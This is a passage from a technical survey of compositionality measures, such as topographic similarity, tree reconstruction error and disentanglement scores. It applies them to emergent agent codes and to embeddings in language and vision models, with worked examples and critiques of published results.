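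Researchers can't avoid the problem by giving agents exactly as many messages as there are objects. For objects with two attributes of 100 values each, a channel with 100 symbols and two positions would be just enough, but none of Chaabouni and colleagues' runs with that channel succeeded. Across their settings with at least 625 objects, the smallest capacity that worked averaged 5.9 times the number of objects. They therefore compared codes only within the same setting when testing for a link between compositionality and generalisation. A difference in topographic similarity between a three-symbol and an eight-symbol channel could come from the channel alone.

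### What to report with a score

A published topographic similarity or TRE is much easier to interpret if the report also gives:

- the distance functions, the type of correlation or composition function, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing any scores;
- the number of objects and attribute values, and whether the score covers every combination or a sample;
- the message length, vocabulary size, number of distinct messages and success rate;
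- the mean and spread of the score over shuffled messages, with the number of shuffles;
- the score of untrained copies of the same network;
- for TRE, the error of the best constant vector and the error on held-out combinations;
- the number of training runs and the spread of scores between them.

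## What the scores say about codes whose structure is known

A low score for an emergent code can mean that the code is disorderly or that the measure doesn't suit it. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by scoring handwritten codes, whose rules are known. Several have done so, often with two measures that Chaabouni and colleagues added because topographic similarity gives little information about how a code combines its parts.

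### Positional and bag-of-symbols disentanglement

Both measures use two quantities from information theory. The entropy of a symbol, H, is the average number of bits needed to specify which symbol occurred. The mutual information between a symbol and an attribute, I, is the number of bits that knowing one saves in specifying the other. Positional disentanglement is

(1/L) Σⱼ [ I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂) ] / H(sⱼ),

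where L is the message length and sⱼ is the symbol at position j. The attribute a₁ is the one that sⱼ carries the most information about, and a₂ is the runner-up. The average leaves out positions where the symbol never changes. The score is 1 if a single attribute determines the symbol at every position.

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement replaces sⱼ with nⱼ, the number of times symbol j occurs in the message, and averages over the vocabulary instead of the positions. It suits codes where order doesn't matter, just as *cats and dogs* means the same as *dogs and cats*.

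Code A (ac, ad, bc, bd) scores 1 on both positional and bag-of-symbols disentanglement. In Code B (ac, bd, ad, bc), the first letter gives the shape, so it contributes 1 to positional disentanglement. The second letter carries no information about colour alone or shape alone, so it contributes 0, and the score is 0.5. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement is also 0.5, because the counts of a and b give the shape while the counts of c and d give neither attribute. Code B's topographic similarity was −0.5.

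### Three miniature languages

Chaabouni and colleagues wrote three small languages to show how the measures differ. Each language describes 16 objects, with two attributes of four values each, in three-symbol messages from a vocabulary of eight symbols. The table gives nine of each language's 16 messages and the scores for the whole language. The last row, which is not in their paper, is the tree reconstruction error (TRE) of an additive fit with the l1 distance, calculated from all 16 messages. The best constant vector has an error of 3 for all three languages.

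| Object | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000 | 000 | 004 |
| 0, 1 | 001 | 001 | 005 |
| 1, 0 | 010 | 120 | 141 |
| 1, 1 | 011 | 121 | 151 |
| 2, 0 | 200 | 230 | 242 |
| 3, 0 | 210 | 310 | 343 |
| 3, 1 | 211 | 311 | 335 |
| 3, 2 | 212 | 321 | 336 |
| 3, 3 | 213 | 331 | 337 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Positional disentanglement | 1 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
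| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0.42 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Additive TRE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Language 1 spells the first attribute with two symbols (00, 01, 20 or 21) and the second attribute with one. Each position depends on only one attribute, so positional disentanglement is perfect and the additive fit is exact. Topographic similarity is lower because some changes to the first attribute, such as from 0 to 3, change two symbols. Of the 48 pairs of objects that differ in a single attribute, 8 have messages two edits apart, as do 51 of the 72 pairs that differ in both. The bag-of-symbols score is low because 0, 1 and 2 each appear in the spelling of both attributes.

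Language 2 would be as regular as Language 1 if its last two messages were 312 and 313 instead of 321 and 331. Those two exceptions out of 16 messages reduce positional disentanglement from 1 to 0.79 and account for the whole additive error of 0.5. The language uses the symbols 0 to 3 for both attributes, so symbol counts give very little information about the attributes.

In Language 3, each message contains one symbol from 0 to 3, used twice, for the first attribute and one symbol from 4 to 7, used once, for the second. Counting symbols therefore identifies the object, and the bag-of-symbols score is 1. But the symbol for the second attribute changes position, coming last in 004 and 335 and in the middle in 141, so positional disentanglement falls to 0.43. The additive fit has its largest error on this language because it assigns each part fixed contributions to fixed positions.

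Languages 2 and 3 have the same topographic similarity score, although one relies mostly on order and the other does not use it. In both, changing the first attribute alone takes at least two edits, while changing the second usually takes one.

The published bag-of-symbols scores don't match the published formula, which divides by the size of the vocabulary. Language 1 uses only four of its eight symbols, so the formula gives 0.21, but the published score is 0.42. Leaving unused symbols and the symbol 0 out of the average reproduces the published scores for all three languages. When comparing scores from two studies, it helps to check which average each used.

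The measures also agree only weakly on trained agents. Across all runs that learned the game, Chaabouni and colleagues found Spearman correlations of 0.08 between topographic similarity and positional disentanglement, 0.38 between topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement, and 0.31 between the two disentanglement scores. They find it reassuring that all three are statistically significant, but at a correlation of 0.08, one score barely predicts the other. Even the 0.38 may partly result from differences in channel capacity, because the runs use many different channels and both scores fall as capacity rises.

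Two trained codes show what intermediate and low positional scores can mean. Both use three symbols to describe objects with two attributes of 100 values each. In the code that scored 0.70, the third symbol mostly gives the first attribute and the second symbol mostly gives the second. When Chaabouni and colleagues shuffled the first two symbols across messages, the trained receiver still got the first attribute right 89% of the time from the third symbol alone. Keeping the first symbol as well raised this to 100%, so the first symbol resolves the cases that the third leaves ambiguous. In the code that scored 0.05, every symbol carried a similar amount of information about both attributes, and the receiver could not guess either attribute correctly more than 8% of the time from any single symbol.

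### Nine codes and seven measures

Korbak and colleagues tested whether the usual measures recognise compositional codes whose meanings do more than intersect. They call a code trivially compositional if the meaning of a message is the intersection of the meanings of its parts, as with *blue circle*. They wrote one such code, six that combine meanings in other ways, and two with no structure, the holistic and random codes. Seven of the nine give each object a two-letter message. These are their examples for four objects:

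| Code | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square | Green circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivially compositional | hf | hi | jf | ji |
| Order-sensitive | dd | da | cd | ca |
| Diagonal | dd | jj | jd | hj |
| Rotated | di | ef | bf | dh |
| Entangled | ii | jd | dd | if |
| Holistic | ia | hj | gc | hg |
| Random | fj | eg | bh | hf |

The rotated code sends the difference and the sum of the colour's and the shape's numbers, as the entangled code does, but without wrapping around. If blue and square are 0 and green and circle are 1, a blue square and a green circle both have a difference of 0, so their messages both begin with d. A blue circle and a green square both have a sum of 1, so their messages both end in f.

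The remaining two codes have messages of varying length. The negation code describes two shapes with one shape word, x for *box*. A blue box is ax and a blue circle is a!x, "blue not-box". In the context-sensitive code, the sender also learns which attributes the receiver needs. For a blue square, it sends e if only the colour matters, c if only the shape matters and ec if both do.

Korbak and colleagues scored the codes, built for 25 colours and 25 shapes where the design allows, with seven measures. Besides TRE, topographic similarity and the two disentanglement scores, they used:

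- conflict count, which pairs each message position with an attribute and counts how often a symbol departs from its usual meaning;
- context independence, which measures how exclusively a symbol and a concept go together;
- generalisation, the accuracy of a new receiver that learns the code from 80% of the objects and is tested on the rest.

TRE was the only measure that gave good scores to all six codes that go beyond intersection. Most of the others gave good scores only to the simplest of these codes, such as those with negation or sensitivity to order. Korbak and colleagues conclude that most measures score more complex composition as a lack of composition.

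Their diagnosis holds for the rotated code. Each letter carries as much information about colour as about shape, so the gap between the two attributes is 0 and positional disentanglement is 0. Topographic similarity is negative because objects that share one attribute always differ in both letters, while some objects that share neither attribute have a letter in common.

The success of TRE depends on the choice of composition function and distance, however. The composition function was linear, because the more flexible network gave even the random code a good score. The distance was cross-entropy, which lets an additive fit reproduce differences and sums that don't wrap around. With the l1 distance, no additive fit to the rotated code beats a constant vector that ignores colour and shape, however many colours and shapes there are. Each first letter belongs to at most one object of any colour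 and at most one of any shape, so raising its score for a whole colour helps with one object and hurts with the others. The linear function does no better with this distance.

Cross-entropy is also why a linear fit can handle the context-sensitive code. The fit can represent "only the colour matters" as a boost to every colour letter. The letter for *blue* then gets boosts from both the context and the object, which puts it ahead of the other colour letters and the letter for the object's shape. This works as long as no letter stands for both a colour and a shape. With the l1 distance, the predicted numbers must match the letters themselves, and adding a context can't switch the letter for *blue* on and off.

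The negation result doesn't show that TRE detects negation, because the derivation of a blue circle in this test is ⟨blue, circle⟩, with no part for *not*. An additive fit can treat !x as an ordinary two-letter word for *circle* and reproduce every message exactly. Testing for negation would need a code that negates several different words, with derivations such as ⟨blue, ⟨not, box⟩⟩.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that TRE can recognise some of these codes if its distance and composition functions suit them. Korbak and colleagues claim this only for a "properly parametrised" version. That is a serious condition when the code's rule is unknown, because the researcher can't tell which version is proper.

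### Synonyms, homonyms and free word order

Natural languages are full of irregularities that do not stop people from understanding new sentences. Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, argues that emergent codes have the same irregularities and that the standard measures mistake them for a lack of structure. He measures four kinds:

- synonymy, where several forms have one meaning, like *loves* and *adores*;
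- homonymy, where one form has several meanings, like *bank*;
- freedom of word order, which Basque allows to a large extent;
- entanglement, where one form combines several pieces of meaning, like *went* for *go* plus past tense.

Free word order alone can ruin most scores. Suppose the sender in Code A keeps its four letters but varies their order, so that a blue circle is ac, a blue square is da, a red circle is cb and a red square is bd. A receiver who ignores order can read every message. But every two messages are two edits apart, so topographic similarity is undefined. Positional disentanglement is 0 and an additive fit does no better than a constant vector, though bag-of-symbols disentanglement is still 1.

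Conklin calculates his measures from the letters that each word produces. For example, he counts how often each letter appears at each position in messages whose subject is *Ollie*. Synonymy is the entropy of these letters at the most predictable position, divided by its maximum possible value. It is 0 if Ollie always gets the same letter there and 1 if every letter is equally likely. Homonymy starts from a letter instead and measures the spread of words it can stand for. The other two measures compare how predictable the positions are for whole roles, such as subject and verb.

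His agents described 15,625 simple sentences of the form *Ollie loves Osgood*, using up to six letters from an alphabet of 26. He trained 20 pairs of agents at each of three network sizes. Averaged over the four measures, variation was 0.50 for the small networks, 0.56 for the medium ones and 0.69 for the large ones, compared with 0.99 for a random code. As the networks grew, topographic similarity fell from 0.21 to 0.19 to 0.14, and positional disentanglement from 0.24 to 0.19 to 0.08. Networks of all three sizes could still describe about 97.5% of held-out sentences from the training distribution.

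A perfectly regular code that Conklin wrote for comparison scored 1.00 on positional disentanglement but only 0.62 on topographic similarity. The small networks' topographic similarity of 0.21 is about a third of the regular code's score, so it looks less like noise than it would if the regular code had scored 1.

Whether the low scores are false negatives depends on what counts as compositional. Conklin takes success on new sentences as proof of compositionality, so for him the low scores of codes that succeed must be wrong. Another criterion is whether the messages themselves show structure. In the small network whose word order varied most, verbs were most often at the start of the message, subjects in the middle and objects at the end, though individual words departed from the pattern. That code had a topographic similarity of 0.28. It has a recognisable grammar but is far from regular,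 and a single score can't convey both facts.

### Fused and overlapping forms

The Spanish verb ending *-amos* marks first person, plural and present tense together. English *sang* marks the past tense with a vowel in the middle of the root. Both forms are systematic, but neither system gives each piece of meaning its own unbroken string. Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025), in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, wrote artificial languages with these properties and measured how the scores changed.

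Their languages have only nine characters, too few for each attribute value to have its own, so most values are spelled with several. This lowers the scores even for a perfectly regular language, which joins unbroken strings in a fixed order. Its topographic similarity is 0.628, presumably because unrelated strings share characters by accident. Its bag-of-symbols disentanglement is 0.076, because every character is used in spelling many different values.

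Interleaving the strings, as in *sang*, hardly changes topographic similarity, which is 0.624, because changing one attribute still changes the same number of characters, only in different places. But the two programs that Gilberti and colleagues used to cut messages into meaningful pieces fail on interleaved strings, because both search for unbroken ones. The same happened with real verbs. At best, the programs found meaningful pieces in 76% of their samples of Spanish conjugations and 8% of their samples of Arabic ones, in which vowel patterns are interleaved with the consonants of the root.

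Fusion, in which one string stands for a combination of values, has the opposite effect and lowers topographic similarity to 0.238. Gilberti and colleagues therefore also compute the score with each possible pair of attributes merged into one, and keep the highest result. This raises the score by 0.175 in the fused language and lowers it by about 0.24 in the regular language. The correction amounts to choosing a better list of attributes for the code. It helps with fusion because the researcher can list all the pairs in advance, but it would not recover the sums and differences in the rotated code.

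In their most extreme language, every attribute value has a nine-character string, and a message is the character-by-character sum of the strings for its attribute values, modulo nine. The topographic similarity is 0.000, the same as for a random language, because changing one attribute changes almost every character, and changing two changes no more. The rule is short, and anyone who knows it and the strings can write every message. But a receiver network failed to reach 99% accuracy within 100 training epochs on either this language or the random one. It would be wrong to conclude from the zero score that the language has no rule, but the score describes fairly well what the language is like for that network.

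Gilberti and colleagues also trained agents to describe 42 "roots" combined with two values of one grammatical attribute and three of another. Topographic similarity averaged 0.247, and every run except one, at 0.507, fell below the range of their Spanish and Arabic samples. In 6 of the 8 runs, the two grammatical attributes were the pair that fused most readily, as in most of the Spanish and Arabic samples. Fusing them requires six forms instead of five, while fusing the roots with either attribute would double or triple the number of root forms.

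### Extracting the parts

Some researchers now look for the parts themselves. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, present an algorithm that builds a dictionary of morphemes, the smallest strings that carry meaning. It takes a list of messages and the set of concepts that each message expresses, and then repeats four steps:

1. Count how often each string and each set of concepts occur together.
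2. Select the pair with the highest mutual information.
3. Delete that pair from every message where it occurs.
4. Start again with what is left.

On artificial languages with known morphemes, the algorithm recovered the dictionary better than two standard word-alignment models. It made the most errors on small datasets, on strings that shared symbols and on non-compositional mappings. In English words it found *-ed* for the past tense, and in image captions it matched both *bicycle* and *bike* to the same object. Synonyms and free order lower topographic similarity, but the algorithm lists synonyms in its dictionary, and shuffling the order of the morphemes had little effect on its results. It considers only unbroken strings, so it would miss the root of *sang*.

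Boldt and Mortensen applied the algorithm to five emergent languages. Two came from games in which the agents saw lists of attributes, and three from games in which they saw pictures of coloured shapes.

| Game | Concepts per morpheme | Synonymy (bits) | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute lists | 1.37 | 1.52 | 0.35 |
| Attribute lists, only true attributes named | 1.55 | 1.91 | 0.39 |
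| Pictures, one target | 1.01 | 2.99 | 0.04 |
| Pictures, set of targets | 1.38 | 1.43 | 0.15 |
| Pictures, shared concept | 1.43 | 1.04 | 0.17 |

A code built from simple parts should have about one concept per morpheme, and a holistic code should have more. If topographic similarity tracked this, it would be highest where there are fewest concepts per morpheme. Boldt and Mortensen found no obvious correlation and say that their sample is too small for definite claims. The rank correlation in the table is +0.7, although one would expect it to be negative, but 12% of random orderings of five languages would reach +0.7 or more. In the third row, nearly all morphemes have a single concept, yet topographic similarity is almost zero. This may be because that language has by far the most synonyms.

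Across the five languages, the average morpheme was between 1.5 and 3.1 symbols long. Both disentanglement scores treat single symbols as the units of the code, so they can be low for a code whose real units are longer.

Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, instead keep single symbols as units and look for the best one-to-one translation into human concepts. They count how often each symbol occurs in messages about each concept, then use a standard matching algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total count. Dividing this total by the number of symbols or concepts, counting whichever is larger in each message, gives a score between 0 and 1. The method also identifies symbols with no concept, concepts with no symbol and symbols that serve several concepts.

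Carmeli and colleagues compared two ways of training the channel in a game where the sender had to identify objects by a single property out of 50. With the first, the sender used only 18 different symbols, so more than half of the properties had no symbol of their own. Topographic similarity was 0.45 and the matching score was 0.38. With the second, the sender used 50 symbols and had a distinct one-symbol message for nearly every property. Topographic similarity fell to 0.07, while the matching score rose to 0.73 and accuracy in the game rose from 0.86 to 0.92. Topographic similarity is not very informative here because any two different one-symbol messages are exactly one edit apart.

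The matching score has a high chance level on small sets because the algorithm always finds the most favourable pairing. Code A gets the maximum of 1. Code B gets 0.75 because the algorithm must pair c and d each with a colour, and each pairing is right half the time, although neither c nor d carries information about colour by itself. The average over all 24 ways of assigning Code A's messages to the four objects is 0.83. As with the other scores, the researcher therefore has to compare the matching score with its value for shuffled messages before reading 0.73 or 0.38 as a degree of compositionality.

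## Results on vector representations of images, phrases and sentences

Disentanglement scores and morpheme dictionaries rely on counting symbols, which vectors inside a network do not have. Tree reconstruction error (TRE) requires only a distance and a way of combining parts, so researchers who study vectors mostly use TRE or a closely related measure, usually with addition as the composition function.

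### An image classifier and a scene encoder

Andreas trained a network to recognise a visual concept from two examples. The images show coloured digits, and a concept is either one attribute or a pair, such as a green digit with a heavy stroke. The network turns each image into a vector, adds the two example vectors, multiplies the sum by a matrix, and applies the tanh function, which maps each coordinate to between −1 and 1. The resulting vector, θ, represents the concept. The network compares θ with the vector of a third image to predict whether that image fits the concept.

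Andreas treated the attributes as primitives and fitted a vector for each on 500 validation examples, combining the vectors by addition and measuring error by cosine distance. He repeated the fit during training. Over ten runs, the networks averaged 75.2% accuracy. Perfect accuracy is impossible because two examples often share more than one attribute.

Andreas wanted to test the information bottleneck account of learning, in which a network first reduces its errors and then compresses its representations, so that they keep less information about the input. He suspected that representations become compositional during compression. As TRE rose and later fell, so did the estimated mutual information between inputs and representations. The correlation between the two was 0.70 over all ten runs, and 0.71 after the mutual information had peaked.

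The estimate of mutual information is the weak point. The network is deterministic, so as long as 500 examples get 500 different vectors, each vector identifies its example and the true mutual information stays at log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. The estimate changes only because the method, which Andreas took from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, first sorts each coordinate into bins. If training pushes coordinates towards −1 and 1, many vectors land in the same end bins and the estimate drops, even though the vectors still differ. Andreas refers readers to a 2018 paper by Saxe and colleagues for the limits of this method.

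The p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ is also too low. With ten independent points, a correlation of 0.70 has a p-value of about 0.02, so the calculation must have treated several epochs of each run as independent. The rise and fall of TRE is well supported for these networks, but the evidence linking it to compression is only suggestive.

The derivation can also describe a whole scene. *Multimodal Generative Models for Compositional Representation Learning* (Wu and Goodman, 2019) used images of geometric shapes and fitted a vector for every colour, shape, size and coordinate. A small network combined these into a vector for each object, and the average of the object vectors was fitted to match the image encoder's vector for the scene. With a linear combining network and Euclidean distance, the error was 4.47 for an encoder trained on images alone and 2.05 for the best encoder trained on images with captions.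 With a three-layer combining network, the errors were 2.61 and 1.62.

The captions may well have helped, since the order was the same with every combining network. But these are raw distances, which depend on the length of each encoder's vectors. More than half of the gap also disappeared with a more flexible combining network.

### Noun compounds and human ratings

Andreas's second experiment is about single phrases instead of whole systems. The vector for *gravy train* should have a larger residual than the vector for *graduate student*, because its meaning is less predictable from its words.

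He trained 100-dimensional word vectors on 250 million words of newspaper text. He treated each compound as one word, so *gravy train* got its own vector, learned from the contexts where the pair occurs. The derivation of a compound is its pair of words, and he again used addition and cosine distance. He then compared each compound's error with people's ratings, from 0 to 5, of how compositional the compound is.

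The correlation between error and rating was −0.34, which has the expected sign, since a low error should go with a high rating. The compounds with the lowest error were *application form*, *polo shirt* and *research project*, and those with the highest were *fine line*, *lip service* and *nest egg*.

A correlation of this size supports little more than the claim that people rate compounds with lower error as more compositional on average. If the errors and ratings are roughly normally distributed, then for two compounds picked at random, people rate the one with the lower error as more compositional about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score is too noisy to tell whether an individual phrase is an idiom.

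Frequency may account for part of the correlation. In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Emmy Liu and Graham Neubig point out that people tend to give higher ratings to the more frequent compounds in this set. A rare compound has a noisier vector because it appears less often in the training text, and a noisy vector fits badly whatever the compound means.

### Taking the parts from the model or fitting them

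Earlier researchers had done the same analysis using the words' own vectors as the parts. Andreas's version differs only in finding the part vectors by search.

How much it matters whether the parts are given or chosen by the search depends on how often each word recurs. Let u and v be the model's vectors for two words, w its vector for the phrase, and d = w − (u + v) the error of the sum. With given parts, the error on the phrase is the length of d. Now suppose the search chooses the parts to match the two single words as well as the phrase, using squared Euclidean distance. If the words occur in no other phrase, the best solution moves each word vector by d/3, which leaves an error of d/3 on the phrase and on each word. The phrase then appears more regular, with a third of its earlier error, because the word vectors have moved to fit it.

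The problem is worse if the data leave out the single words. A phrase then fits exactly if one of its words occurs in no other phrase, because that word's vector can be whatever the phrase requires. This freedom disappears when words recur in many phrases whose errors point in different directions. Fitted word vectors therefore need several phrases to constrain them, whereas given word vectors can be used on a phrase whose words occur only once.

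A model can fail the test with given parts and still be regular, as the earlier example of adding a constant to every phrase showed. The test with fitted parts checks only whether each word makes some consistent contribution, which need not resemble the word's own vector.

Even when the parts are given, the composition function needs to be restricted, because a lookup table can fit the data as closely as any function. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) uses such a table in a proof about sentence vectors.

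### Phrases in language models

Liu and Neubig used given parts, namely a model's own vectors for the two grammatical pieces of a phrase. Their 823,000 phrases came from newspaper articles and other English texts, and the vectors from BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, four language models released between 2018 and 2021. The vector was either the one at a single token (an opening marker, or GPT-2's last token) or the average over all tokens. They tried six ways of predicting the whole:

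- the left piece alone, or the right piece alone;
- the sum of the two pieces;
- a weighted sum, with one fitted weight per piece;
- a weighted sum plus a fitted constant vector (an affine function);
- a small neural network.

Liu and Neubig fitted the functions on 90% of the phrases and tested them on others. The raw similarities were nearly all high. For RoBERTa's opening marker, even the left part of a phrase alone had a cosine similarity of 0.9985 with the whole. These high values are weak evidence of composition because these models' vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so Liu and Neubig divided the prediction's distance from the true phrase by its distance from a random phrase. A ratio of 1 means that the prediction is no closer to the true phrase than to a random one.

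These are the ratios for the averaged vectors:

| Model | Left piece | Right piece | Sum | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| DeBERTa | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The affine function does well, and Liu and Neubig conclude that phrase vectors have a fairly predictable affine structure. But the right piece alone does almost as well, and better than the plain sum, so much of the good fit may come from averaging overlapping text. In English grammar trees the right piece is often much longer, as when *he* joins *said simultaneously, "I wish they were emeralds"*, and the average over the whole phrase is mostly an average over the right piece's tokens. If context did not change the token vectors, the phrase vector would be exactly a length-weighted average of the vectors of its pieces.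 Consistent with this, longer phrases scored as more compositional, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.79 for the three models that Liu and Neubig report.

The opening marker in DeBERTa shows how badly a raw score can mislead. The affine function reached a cosine similarity of 0.9997, the highest of the six functions for that vector. Its ratio was 0.94, so the prediction was hardly closer to the right phrase than to a random one. (The published ratios for BERT's opening marker and GPT-2's last token are identical in all six rows, probably through a copying error.)

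To compare the models with people, Liu and Neubig matched each idiom with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical pattern and similar frequency, such as *school of hard knocks* with *field of social studies*. Three annotators rated 1,001 phrases on a scale from 1 to 3. The correlation between their ratings and the models' scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.19, and was highest for RoBERTa's start token. Scores from that token also best separated idioms from their matched phrases, with the idiom scoring lower 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

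With RoBERTa's averaged vectors, *advertisement revenue* scored among the least compositional phrases, while people chose *gravy train* and *shrinking violet*. Liu and Neubig interpret these results as showing that the models fail to distinguish idioms from other phrases. The measure could also be at fault, since the score depends so strongly on length that meaning can have little effect on it.

### Text embedding models

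Embedding models turn a text into one vector so that a program can search by meaning. In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial embedding models, from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as BERT. For 8,956 English compounds such as *bookstore* and *hamstring*, they predicted each compound's vector from the vectors of its two words.

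Averaged over the three newer models, the cosine similarity between predicted and true vectors was 0.772 for plain addition and 0.868 for a linear map fitted by ridge regression. A small neural network did no better than the linear map. BERT scored 0.891 with addition, higher than any of the newer models.

But BERT's vectors are similar to one another anyway. As a control, Nagar and colleagues took 1,000 random pairs of compounds and compared the distribution of similarities within these pairs with that of the predictions. Their index is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. For predictions made by addition, the index was 0.29 for BERT and about 0.82 for each of the newer models, which reverses the ranking.

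Random pairs are a fairly weak control, because *bookstore* will resemble *book* more than it resembles *seashell* even if *store* adds nothing. Comparing the sum with each word alone is a more demanding test. Nagar and colleagues did this with simple colour phrases, and for the Google and Mistral models *red* plus *ball* was closer to *red ball* than either word was. The sum was also closer to *red ball* than the phrase *ball is red-colored* was, though not as close as *red-colored ball*.

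They also tested 10,000 invented compounds, such as *zoodough*, and found nearly the same similarities as for real ones (0.862 against 0.854 for Mistral with addition). They conclude that compositionality comes from the models' architecture and not from training. The result shows that a model can treat a compound regularly without having seen it, but it doesn't separate architecture from training, because every model they tested was trained. A high average similarity also isn't entirely desirable, since a good vector for *hamstring* should not be close to *ham* plus *string*.

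Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, fitted vectors for the parts instead. They used 2,458 requests to a booking assistant, each labelled with the kinds of information it contains, such as location, theatre name and genre. The 47 labels appeared in 90 combinations. They averaged the sentence vectors for each combination, which removes much of the variation that an additive fit would have counted as error.

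Guo and colleagues then fitted one vector per label on 89 combinations, predicted the average for the one left out, and repeated this for every combination. If no combination were left out, 47 free vectors could explain up to about half of the variance among 90 averages even with random labels. For the control, they shuffled the labels 100 times and repeated the whole procedure.

The error ratio in the table is the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) with real labels divided by the distance with shuffled labels, calculated from the published similarities. The last column shows how often the true average was among the five nearest to the prediction.

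| Model | Similarity, real labels | Similarity, shuffled labels | Error ratio | In nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.44 | 59% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.44 | 57% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.35 | 52% |
| BERT, untrained | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.98 | 44% |
| BERT, after 2 million steps | 0.954 | 0.909 | 0.51 | 48% |

With shuffled labels, the first three models placed the true average in the nearest five only 4% to 5% of the time. So the labels make additive contributions that carry over to a new combination, though a lot of error remains. Llama 2 (2023) has the smallest error ratio of the three but the worst retrieval.

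The untrained BERT has the highest similarity in the table, and shuffling the labels barely changes it. Guo and colleagues attribute this to initialisation and say that additive structure emerges with training. But in their retrieval test, the untrained network already finds the right combination 44% of the time, and two million steps of training add only four percentage points. Requests with the same labels tend to share words, so even an untrained network can give them similar vectors. The error ratio also hardly improves after the first 20,000 steps, when it is already 0.53.

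In SBERT, the ratio falls from 0.51 at the input to 0.34 at layer 5, then rises to 0.44 at the final layer, layer 6. Guo and colleagues suggest that the final layer specialises for the model's task.

### Vision-language models

CLIP and similar models put images and captions in one space and usually scale every vector to length 1. The vectors then lie on a sphere, but the sum of two points on a sphere is generally not on it. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) describes a method that splits image vectors into object and attribute directions in a flat space tangent to the sphere, adds the directions there, and projects the sum back onto the sphere. Researchers use the composed vectors to recognise object-attribute pairs, which is an easier test than reconstruction because the correct pair's vector only has to be closer to the image than the other pairs' vectors are.

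*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) compares vectors for coloured shapes without fitting vectors for their parts. In all three models, objects that share a colour or a shape have more similar vectors than objects that share neither, and the similarity depends little on which colour or shape they share. The paper takes this as evidence that colour and shape have separate dimensions.

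The pattern is what an additive system with evenly spaced parts would produce, but it can also occur when colour and shape interact. Let b be the cosine similarity of two objects that share only a colour, c that of two objects that share only a shape, and d that of two objects that share neither. If these values are the same for every colour and shape, the vectors are exactly additive only when b + c = 1 + d. Values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for b, c and d satisfy this equation, while 0.3, 0.3 and 0 have the same ordering but do not.

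In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) give a reason to expect additive structure. They consider linear classifiers that predict each concept from an image's vector and are trained on only some combinations of concepts. They require the classifiers to get every combination right, and to predict the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they are trained on. For concepts with two values each and a standard training method, they prove that each image vector must be a sum of vectors, one for each of the image's concept values, and that the change from one value to another of one concept, such as colour, must be at right angles to the same kind of change in another concept, such as shape.

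TRE does not measure whether the vector changes for different attributes are at right angles. In an earlier example with a TRE of 0, the change from blue to red nearly cancelled the change from circle to square, so objects that differed in both attributes had almost the same representation. This can't happen when the changes are at right angles, because changing both attributes then moves the vector further than changing either one alone.

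Uselis and colleagues call the requirement of unchanged probabilities an idealisation, so real models need not satisfy the theorem exactly. They found that vectors in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO can only partly be written as sums, and that the parts are nearly perpendicular. Their concept lists also don't record which attribute belongs to which object, so a good fit would not show that a model encodes these pairings.

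## Whether high scores predict generalisation and ease of learning

The theorem by Uselis and colleagues links additive structure to generalisation for idealised classifiers. In communication games, researchers can test this link directly by withholding some attribute combinations during training, scoring the code that emerges, and checking whether agents with higher-scoring codes do better on the withheld objects. They can also train a new receiver on a finished code and measure how quickly it learns.

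Scores predict ease of learning fairly well, but they predict generalisation only in some experiments. Much of the variation between experiments comes from how many combinations the agents saw in training and what the receiver had to output.

### Reconstruction error and reward

Andreas withheld a third of the possible object pairs from each of his 100 pairs of agents. Agents with lower-TRE codes lost less reward when they moved from familiar to withheld object pairs (the correlation between TRE and this loss was 0.50). But these agents also tended to earn less reward overall (the correlation of 0.57 mentioned earlier).

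Trivial codes partly explain the link with reward. They also raise the correlation with the loss, because agents that earn little in training can't lose much on new objects. They don't fully explain that correlation, though, which was still 0.6 among the pairs that earned more than 0.5 on withheld objects.

Andreas also searched his runs for codes that generalise about equally well despite different scores. One had a TRE of 4.30, and its agents earned 0.78 in training and 0.61 on withheld objects. The other was the partly regular code described earlier, with a TRE of 2.96, and its agents earned 0.75 and 0.59. So a code with a worse TRE doesn't necessarily generalise worse. Because he chose these two codes to make this point, they don't show how common such cases are. Neither pair of agents came close to full reward on the withheld objects, so the example leaves open whether a code with a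 high TRE can generalise perfectly.

### Low scores with near-perfect generalisation

Chaabouni and colleagues varied the number of attributes, the number of values, the message length and the vocabulary size, which gave 141 settings. Within each setting, they correlated accuracy on unseen combinations with topographic similarity, positional disentanglement and bag-of-symbols disentanglement. At least one of the three correlations was significant at the 1% level in only 4 settings, about as many as chance alone would produce with three tests per setting.

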